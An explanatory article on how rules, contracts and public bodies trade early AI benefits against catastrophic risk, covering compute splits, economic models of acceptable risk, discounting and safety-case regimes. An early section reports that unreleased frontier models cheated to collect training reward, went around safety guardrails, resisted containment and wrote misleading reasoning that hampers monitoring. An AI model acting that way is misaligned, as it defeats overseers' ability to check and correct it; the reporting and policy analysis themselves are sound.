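# Institutions for trading near-term AI gains against long-run safety

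## What is being traded, and who decides

Institutions for trading near-term AI gains against long-run safety are the rules, contracts and public bodies that people use to decide how much of AI's early benefit to give up to make a lasting disaster less likely, and to keep to that decision. The early benefits are revenue, new medicines and faster economic growth. The disaster, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, is much less certain. A few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, currently make most of the decisions that affect this risk. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

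### A finished model that some of its makers would not release

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is better than anything on sale and would earn a lot of money. Some of the people who built it think it is unsafe to release.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both in roughly this position in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain. Part of the worry is about reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models get better at collecting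 the reward by cheating, sometimes by going around a safety guardrail. The strongest models also write down less of their reasoning, or write down a misleading version of it, which makes them harder to monitor.

Staff disagreed about the remedy. Some thought the problem was fixable, some wanted to stop training new models, and staff also debated keeping future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed work on a recent model to allow for more security. Mills relies on anonymous sources and doesn't say how many employees share the fear, so the story is better evidence that staff disagree than of which view is prevailing.

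The same decision had come up in public that summer. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over possible "critical" cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed its stated safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September OpenAI had decided to release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Both companies were then preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic also had an exploratory "Model 2" that it used heavily for coding and data generation and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

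A developer has more options than full release or none, and each gives up something different. A partial release gives up some revenue. Using the model only internally gives up all of its revenue but keeps its help with research, along with whatever danger comes from running it. Only not training the model removes both the research help and the danger.

### A hundred units of computing power

The first thing a developer trades is time on chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes three uses of a developer's computing power. Serving customers means running finished models on paid tasks, such as coding or answering questions. Capability research means building stronger models and finding better ways to build them. Safety research tries to make models less likely to do harm. A chip can do only one of these at a time. Anthropic, in the filing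 for its share offering, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool".

Gan's starting split, out of every 100 units, is 50 for capability research, 45 for customers and 5 for safety research. If the developer wants to double safety research to 10 units, the extra five must come from capability research, customers or both.

| | Starting split | Customers give up five | Capability research gives up five |
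|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| Capability research | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Safety research | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Immediate cost | none | about 6 percent of the value of customer services | the strongest models arrive about 0.6 months later |

The costs in the last row follow from Gan's formulas, in which the value of customer services and the pace of research both rise with the square root of the computing power used. At full speed, development in this scenario takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts. The second option also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models. The five units double the safety share but speed up safety learning by only about a fifth, because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half also has square-root returns. All of these values are assumptions, chosen so that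 the trade can be calculated.

Real splits are harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users. At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Gan's reading of the company's accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of that month. If research had used the remaining 73 percent of computing power, safety work would have taken a little over 4 percent of the total. The true figure is probably lower, since the 73 percent also includes free users and the company's own internal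 use.

The 6 percent figure is based on best-effort labels. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing power. Much of the rest went to experiments, which can be hard to label. An experiment on how a model reasons, for example, could belong in either research row of the table. Some safety work also makes models more capable, so it takes less away from capabilities than the table suggests.

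Developers spend most of their money on these units. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compared the three companies for which it had figures, Anthropic and the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai. Its data put computing power at about 70 percent of expenses for Anthropic in 2025, 57 percent for Minimax and 62 percent for Z.ai. The Anthropic figure relies on press reports of its finances, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports firmer numbers from the company's later filing: $5.6 billion spent on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

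Developers are buying more chips, but they still have to choose how to use them. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and even that would not meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In the meantime, companies ration computing power. Tech Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped its Sora video model partly to free up capacity, and that Anthropic began metering use in peak weekday hours. Developers also sign for most of their capacity years ahead, so the amount they have in any given month is roughly fixed, although it grows quickly over time. In Gan's scenario, total computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share for safety also doubles without cuts to other work. Even so, the computing power added for safety could have been used for something else.

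### Safety investment, catastrophe and the hazard rate

A developer invests in safety when it spends computing power, money or staff time, or accepts delay, to make AI less likely to cause serious harm. Holding back a finished model can count, but how much it counts depends partly on how the developer uses the chips that would have served the model's customers. If it uses them to train the model's successor, it gives up revenue but may gain little safety.

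Here, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of a civilisation, including human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI. The 2026 cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, for which unreleased models were responsible, was serious but not a catastrophe, because the victims could repair the damage and the rest of the world carried on. Such incidents matter to the long-run question mainly as evidence of how likely something worse is.

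The hazard rate expresses that likelihood as the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year safely is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886, so the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. It is less than 12 percent because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so each month's 1 percent applies only if the earlier months passed safely. Over ten years, the same monthly rate gives about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, and even half that rate gives about 45 percent.

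Gan takes the scenario's risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimated chance of losing control during the 18 months is 75 percent at full speed, with 25 percent as a lower case. Spread evenly, those figures correspond to hazard rates of about 7.4 and 1.6 percent a month, but Gan places most of the hazard late because a stronger model is more dangerous. All of these rates are informed opinions rather than measurements, and a reader who starts from a much lower one will get a very different answer about what safety is worth.

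### Externalities and commitment devices

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it, as smoke from a factory falls on the neighbours. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe would be ruined, but its shareholders could lose no more than their shares were worth. The rest of the loss would fall on people who never bought the product, including people not yet born. Harm to a paying customer is different because the customer can refuse the product, sue, or ask for a lower price.

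Benefits spill over as well. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians who pay Anthropic nothing can now build on it. A company that captures only part of the good it does has some reason to go too slowly. This works against the company's incentive to go too fast when it bears only part of the harm. Which effect is larger depends on the hazard rate and on how much the early benefits are worth.

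A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes or prevents breaking a promise later. A saver who distrusts herself, for example, might choose an account that charges for early withdrawals. Frontier developers already have powerful commitment devices, and most of them bind the company to growth. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing power and infrastructure. That is about twelve years of revenue at the rate of that second quarter. The burden is lighter than this ratio makes it look, because revenue is growing fast and some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years. But the company has promised the money whether or not it later thinks its newest model is safe to sell.

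### How much, who, and how to make it hold

Arguments about cases like the one in November tend to treat three separate questions as one. How much gain is it right to give up for a given cut in risk? Who should make that choice? What will hold them to it when it becomes harder to keep to?

Settling one of these questions does not settle the others. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Two people could share that complaint about who decides while disagreeing completely about the odds of a catastrophe. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, raised a different problem: companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals, as Fortune (2026) reported. An executive in that position might judge the risk correctly and have full authority to act on that judgment, but still fail to stick to it.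 In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and have independent auditors assess the controls. The accord partly addresses the third question but barely addresses the first because, as Gan points out, it sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

Anthropic's formal rules for who decides are unusual. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The outsiders who would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe have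 no vote, though part of the trustees' role is to consider the long-term benefit of humanity.

Unlike a good intention, an institution still works when the person in charge would rather it did not. It needs a rule specific enough that someone could clearly break it, and somebody other than the decision-maker who can see a breach and act on it. It also has to outlast the people who set it up. By this test, Anthropic's statement that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost is an intention, however sincere, because no release date or test result would contradict it. The trust's power over the board comes much closer to being an institution, although replacing directors is a clumsy way to decide what happens to one model.

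Company safety frameworks are a harder case. In these documents, a developer sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's contains a definite rule that the company must halt further development of a model at the "critical" level until safeguards meet a set standard. But most frameworks are voluntary, no standardised external audits exist, and an earlier study found that companies kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. OpenAI did slow Astra down, which counts in favour of its framework, but we cannot tell from this episode what would have happened if the company had wanted to ignore the framework.

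Committing to a rule early also has a drawback. Evidence about AI risk arrives slowly while capability rises fast, so acting early may entrench a rule that does not work, and waiting may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Gan's results give some reason to think that committing early can add little risk. Gan compared a regulator who fixes the three shares of computing power in advance with one who already knows how well safety research works. At the main budget studied, the first regulator's choice raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points relative to the second's, provided that safety work did not also speed up capability. When it did, the gap was as large as 5.9 points. The added risk from committing early therefore seems to depend less on how productive safety research is than on whether anyone can tell it apart from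 capability research.

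## How much faster progress is worth a given risk

Deciding how much gain to give up for a given cut in risk requires measuring money and survival in the same unit. Economists estimate the dollar value of survival from the risks people already take for pay or convenience. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, working paper 2023, journal article 2024) applies this measure to a technology that makes everyone richer and might kill everyone.

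### When to switch the AI off

Suppose an advanced AI makes consumption (what people buy and use) grow at a rate g per year, and each year of running it carries a chance d of human extinction. Society chooses only the number of years, T, to run it. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−dT). Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors keep their new standard of living permanently. Population size and the discount rate then scale the value of every option equally, so they don't affect the choice of T.

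That leaves e^(−dT) × u(c) to maximise. Here u(c) is utility, the well-being that a year at consumption c brings, with death counted as zero. One more year of AI costs d × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times the well-being from each extra unit. Society should stop when the cost catches up with the gain:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. If g is 10 percent and d is 1 percent, the right side is 10. The AI should run until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

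How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows, which economists describe with a risk-aversion coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, called log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is set to 1, utility is 6 + ln c, and so is the value of a year of life. That value reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

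At a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. That value reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries about a 4 percent chance of extinction. Both results match Jones's table.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
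| 1.5 | 2.25-fold | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for 1.5 isn't in Jones's paper but follows from the same steps. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

If the yearly risk d is 2 percent instead of 1, g/d falls to 5. Someone on average US consumption already values a year of life at more than that, so they should not switch the AI on, whatever the coefficient. Jones calls both values of d "completely made up", and no available evidence could show which is closer to the truth. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for setting policy. It also implies that rich and poor people should disagree. At a coefficient of 2, someone living on half of average US consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption,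 and would want the AI to run even at a yearly risk of 3 percent.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

With a coefficient of 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better. If the alternative were to stay at today's living standards forever, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to one in seven in exchange for infinite consumption. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually deliver much of the same gain without that risk. In a fuller version of the model that includes this growth, Jones finds that the highest acceptable risk is 7 percent for infinite consumption and 5 percent for growth of 10 percent a year. Log utility has no upper limit, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust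 log utility for stakes this large.

Longer lives change the answer much more than wealth does. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and the cut-off for the 10 percent growth case rises from 5 to 29 percent. This is partly because extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra consumption does. The gain is also in the same unit as the loss, since extinction would take away years of life.

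The 29 percent figure applies only if people need the dangerous system to live longer. If weaker models could find most of the same medicines, people could have those medicines without the risk. The figure also depends on how the planner counts people. Jones holds births constant, so fewer deaths mean a growing population, and the extra people add to the total value. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blog post, varies this part of the calculation and gets acceptable risks ranging from 8 percent, when extra people add less and less value, to 52 percent.

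### How much to spend on safety

The stopping rule takes the risk as given. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much of GDP should go to making it safer. Jones motivates the question by comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

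In Jones's baseline, a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. A life is worth 180 years of consumption, the risk-aversion coefficient is 2, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

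The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending that share of GDP a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, at a GDP per person of $85,000. This lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy probably arises because the March 2025 draft mismatches units, counting ten years of spending toward reducing the risk but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If the cost includes all ten years, the first dollar spent against a 1 percent risk returns only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent.

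Heavy spending can still be justified, but only at a higher risk. With the cost corrected, the same model justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Anyone who accepts those estimates should want far more safety investment than exists today, even if they place no value on future generations. This leaves open who should pay and whether a spending floor for developers would be a good way to collect the money.

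### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would lead to cures for ageing and disease, delaying it by a year would mean that some of those people die when they could have been saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes these deaths seriously and judges the timing of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) only by the interests of people now alive.

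The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33 percent.

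If the goal is to maximise expected years, a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth roughly as much as 40 years for certain. Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom grants that few would even flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore also tries a version in which later years add less value, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. But in the simple choice between launching and never launching, this lowers the highest acceptable risk only from about 97 percent to about 93 percent, so the high tolerance for risk comes mainly from the assumed 1,400 years.

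The more useful question is how long to wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting pays as long as a year of safety work saves more expected life than the year's ordinary deaths take away. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | now | 50% |
| 10% | after 9.4 years | 19% |
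| 50% | after 3.9 years | 3% |

A long wait makes sense only if safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Waiting mostly leads to more deaths if the work achieves very little, while fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes everyone has a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which makes waiting look worse than it is. The actual rate is only about 0.8 percent, or 62 million deaths a year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate in the formula lowers the risk at which launching becomes best from 19 percent to about 6 percent. People alive today would then want to wait considerably longer, at least until they had aged enough for their death rate to rise.

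In Bostrom's more detailed models, the pace of safety work varies. He expects it to be fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 are the nearest example so far, although it was unclear whether their makers could test them safely. Bostrom also lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could backfire, and he does not recommend a policy.

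The calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future people, which is a choice of method rather than a finding. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply defended the focus on existing people as one part of a fuller moral view.

### Discounting money and discounting lives

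Most economic analysis does count later people, at a discount. The standard tool is the Ramsey formula:

discount rate = ρ + γ × g

The first term, ρ, is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being counts for less just because it comes later. The second term is the risk-aversion coefficient, γ, times the growth rate of consumption, g, and it is included because people will be richer later, so an extra dollar will do less for them. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 2 and growth at 2 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent, and $1,000 of extra consumption in 30 years is worth about $220 today. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, the discount rate would be 21 percent and the same $1,000 would be worth about $2.

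Diminishing marginal utility, which also makes infinite consumption a small gain in Jones's model, is a reason to discount future money but not future lives. That people in 2056 will be rich is no reason to care less about whether they are alive, so only ρ, the rate of pure time preference, should reduce the weight of their lives. At 1 percent, a life saved in 30 years counts for about 74 percent of a life saved now. Analysts who apply a 5 percent or 21 percent rate to extinction itself are discounting the loss of humanity as if it were a loss of consumption.

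Because ρ compounds, even a rate of 1 percent a year makes one death today outweigh about 22,000 deaths a thousand years from now. It is hard to see why a person's date of birth should matter so much when their place of birth should not. Defenders of a positive rate reply that people may care more about those close to them in time, as they do about family, and that a government answers to living voters. They also point out that with ρ at zero, a long enough future could oblige each generation to give up nearly everything for the next. This last objection is serious for saving and investment but matters less for catastrophe, because a generation that prevents a catastrophe also protects itself.

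A better reason for discounting is that later people may not exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the discount rate ρ include natural and unavoidable extinction risk, but an estimate they cite puts humanity's natural risk below one in 870,000 per year, which would justify almost no discounting. People create the large risks, and including those in ρ is circular, because the discount rate then depends on the policy it is supposed to help choose.

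Suppose each year of civilisation is worth 1 and pure time preference is 1 percent. If the hazard rate is also 1 percent a year, the whole future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50. Cutting the hazard rate to 0.1 percent raises that to about 91. A planner who had fixed the discount rate at 2 percent, to allow for the original hazard, would still value the future at 50 and miss the gain. Planners can avoid this error by leaving the hazard rate out of the discount rate and calculating how each policy changes the hazard rate.

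Expecting extinction can make it more likely. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) studies a model in which both individual mortality and extinction risk make people discount the future, and concludes that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it. People who expect extinction soon have less future to protect, so they may spend less on safety.

### Counting future people in full

Longtermists hold that future people matter as much as present ones and that there may be a great many of them. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points then saves 100 million future lives in expectation, more than the 62 million people who die in a year of waiting. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses, assuming AI would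 have prevented all those deaths.

Both groups could therefore favour waiting when safety research is going well, but they disagree when it is slow. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be rational to accept even for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

Caring more about the distant future can also justify taking more risk. In Jones's first paper, with a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption as the prize, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not affect lifespans. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. With births constant, fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later year, and with little discounting, the additional people account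 for most of the total well-being. Anyone who finds 91 percent absurd has reason to doubt the method of adding up well-being across ever larger populations. That method is also why the trillion future people count for so much.

The philosopher David Thorstad offers another argument against the astronomical value. Suppose every century is equally good and carries the same extinction risk r. If we survive this century, the expected number of further centuries is 1/r. Removing this century's risk therefore adds r × 1/r, or one century in expectation, whatever r is. A higher risk makes removing it more likely to save us, but it also shortens the future we can expect afterward. To get an astronomical value, one has to assume that the risk is high now and will later fall to almost nothing, which is known as the "time of perils" hypothesis. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*,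 Thorstad considers economic growth the best argument for this hypothesis, but not a convincing one.

### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make that argument, and they draw a surprising conclusion from it: speeding up technology in general can lower the total risk of catastrophe. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some technologies are dangerous for as long as they exist, so each level of technology has its own hazard rate.
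2. If the hazard rate never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and faster growth cannot make it any more certain.
3. If the hazard rate does eventually fall, faster growth gets the world through the dangerous levels in less time.
4. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so society spends more on safety and the hazard rate does fall.
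5. So faster growth usually lowers the total risk.

Premise 3 is mostly arithmetic. If the world takes 50 years to pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, it has a 61 percent chance of surviving. At twice the speed, the stage takes 25 years and the chance rises to 78 percent. Stopping halfway would leave the world facing the 1 percent annual risk indefinitely. In the main simulation, which starts from a hazard rate of 0.1 percent today, the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead adds about 0.7 percentage points.

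The first premise is less secure for AI. Nuclear weapons are dangerous as long as they exist, but much of the danger from AI may come from creating and releasing each new model. Jones's AI model treats risk this way. If each step carries a fixed risk, taking the steps faster doesn't change the total risk, but never taking the most dangerous ones lowers it. If rushing makes each step riskier, going faster can raise the total risk. The authors say that this case remains ambiguous even under ideal policy.

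Their result also concerns faster growth in all technologies, including those that protect people, rather than in AI capabilities alone. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology advances, and a large enough acceleration reduces a positive chance of survival to zero. AI safety research could resemble that example if it depends mainly on how many years researchers have, or the main model if stronger AI speeds it up. The 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes more cautiously that the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. That rules out permanent stagnation as the safe choice, but it leaves open whether AI in particular is now moving too fast.

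The optimistic conclusion depends mostly on premise 4, that society will buy safety as it grows richer. In the model, this premise requires a risk-aversion coefficient above 1. At 1 or below, even an ideal planner keeps favoring consumption over safety so much that catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The premise also requires safety spending effective enough to lower the hazard rate without making the world poorer, and a planner who balances consumption and safety well. The authors accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

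Competition can make such a failure last. In the forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter pointed out that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich a country becomes. The failure may also last because of who holds the wealth. People who would lose their lives in a catastrophe become more willing to pay for safety as they grow richer. A frontier developer also grows richer, but its shareholders would bear only a tiny part of that loss, and they can put the extra money into a larger model.

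## Turning long-run sustainability into a rule that can be checked

A richer society will not necessarily spend enough on safety, so one that wants more safety has to require it and needs a test of whether the requirement is met. Economists have looked for a similar test for natural resources, because people alive today can use up oil, forests and clean air that later generations will want. Solow (1992), in *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, gave a usable definition, under which a path is sustainable if every future generation has "the option of being as well off as its predecessors". A sustainability criterion for AI would be a test that development has to keep passing so that today's gains do not destroy that option.

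### Losses that wealth can and cannot replace

Solow argued that we owe later generations a standard of living rather than any particular thing, with rare exceptions such as Yosemite. A generation may burn its oil if it leaves enough machinery, knowledge and skill to make up for it. Economists call this weak sustainability. To check it, they add up the value of everything a generation hands on, including factories, forests and education. This total, called inclusive wealth, must not fall. Randall (2020), in *On Intergenerational Commitment, Weak Sustainability, and Safety*, notes that the World Bank and the UN Environment Programme publish such accounts for more than 200 countries.

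Strong sustainability requires people to keep certain things whatever else grows. Neumayer (2013), in *Weak versus strong sustainability*, describes its dispute with weak sustainability as a disagreement over whether other kinds of capital can replace natural capital. In some cases they clearly can't. DesRoches (2020), in *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, models staying alive as a list of conditions that must all be met, so someone with plenty of water and no oxygen still dies. Randall favours a compromise in which inclusive wealth must not fall and people must also keep adequate stocks of a few truly critical resources.

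Much of what AI may use up fits the weak version. If AI makes an occupation's skills worthless but leaves people healthier and better paid, later generations may be better off on balance. Extinction doesn't fit, because nobody is left to receive the compensation. A permanent loss of control is a less obvious case, since people might survive and enormous wealth might surround them. But if AI systems decide how to use that wealth, people have lost the option in Solow's definition, and their welfare depends on how the systems treat them.

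The more important difference is whether recovery is possible. Randall discusses a model by Barfuss and colleagues in which people can exploit a resource hard, which yields more but may make it collapse, or gently, which yields less but is safe. Suppose hard use yields twice as much, the yearly chance of collapse is 1 percent, and a collapsed resource has a 10 percent chance of recovering each year. In the long run the resource is healthy 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91 percent, of the time, so hard use yields about 1.8 times as much as gentle use. If recovery is impossible, the long-run average yield of hard use is zero, even if it yields a thousand times as much as gentle use before the collapse. Savings, insurance and trade with luckier regions help people through a collapse they can recover from, but not through a permanent one that happens everywhere.

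So strong sustainability fits an irreversible catastrophe better, but a workable rule also has to specify a risk small enough to accept. One way to rule out trading survival for other goods is to give survival infinite value. But then a plan with a 1 percent chance of survival is worth as much as a plan with a 99 percent chance, since any positive fraction of infinity is infinite. DesRoches rejects absolute infinite values and instead treats survival as infinitely valuable relative to ordinary goods. This ranks the two plans correctly, but taken literally, it would forbid accepting a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for cancer. Randall points out that even a safe policy is unsustainable if it leaves people below subsistence.

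### Energy and water

"Sustainable AI" more often refers to the electricity and water that data centres use. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 percent of the world's total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Those figures cover all data centres, of which AI is a growing part. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres in the United States used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and about 66 billion litres of water on site. European Union law requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy a model consumes, but this documentation goes to regulators, not the public.

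Weak sustainability is a suitable standard for most of these environmental effects, because people can build more power stations and put a price on water. But a company could run every chip on solar power and still train a model that escapes human control, so a good environmental record is almost no evidence that the company will avoid a catastrophe.

### Four forms a criterion can take

A regulator can turn long-run sustainability into a rule by weighting risk in a cost-benefit analysis, capping the risk, requiring a minimum amount of safety work, or stopping development until the developer shows evidence.

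The cost-benefit weight puts weak sustainability into practice. An agency prices each percentage point of catastrophe risk and subtracts the result from the benefits. Its economists need a probability, a value for the loss, a value for the gains and a discount rate, and much of their information will come from the developer. A developer that wants a favourable result has to skew only one of these numbers, for example by claiming credit for cures that a safer model would also have found.

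A risk ceiling limits the probability of catastrophe, regardless of the benefits. Outside assessors have to estimate that probability because the developer has an interest in a low figure. Companies can still lobby for lenient assessors, and a cap on each company does not limit the industry's combined risk. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, the combined monthly risk is about 3 percent, and with ten companies it is almost 10 percent.

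Auditors can check a rule that sets a minimum share of computing power, money or staff for safety without having to forecast anything. The simplest way to cheat is to relabel capability research as safety research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety computing power, so that any company hiding capability research there would be giving it to rivals. But companies might then keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments. Even when companies comply honestly, most of the danger can remain. In the racing model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a 25 percent safety share for every developer lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

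A gate keeps a model from training, internal use or release until the developer has made its case. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for treating a system as safe enough where it will be used. The developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The developer therefore chooses which evidence to present, and perhaps who reviews it. A gate is also weak if the reviewers can only advise, or if it opens automatically when they miss a deadline. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government conduct the main examination itself and supervise private verifiers. Developers could choose some of those verifiers, but the government would eventually assign one for each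 area of risk.

### The AI Futures Project's safety-case regime

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe a regime that combines a gate with a risk ceiling. The government appoints several outside assessors and gives them employee-level access to each frontier developer. Each assessor estimates the existential risk from each company's operations over a specified future period. The government takes a weighted average of the estimates for each company, using the same weights for every company, and requires that average to stay under a cap, such as 1 percent a month. The estimates have to cover future risk because nobody could correct the rule after an existential catastrophe. They also cover all of a company's operations, so it can't avoid the cap by keeping a dangerous model internal.

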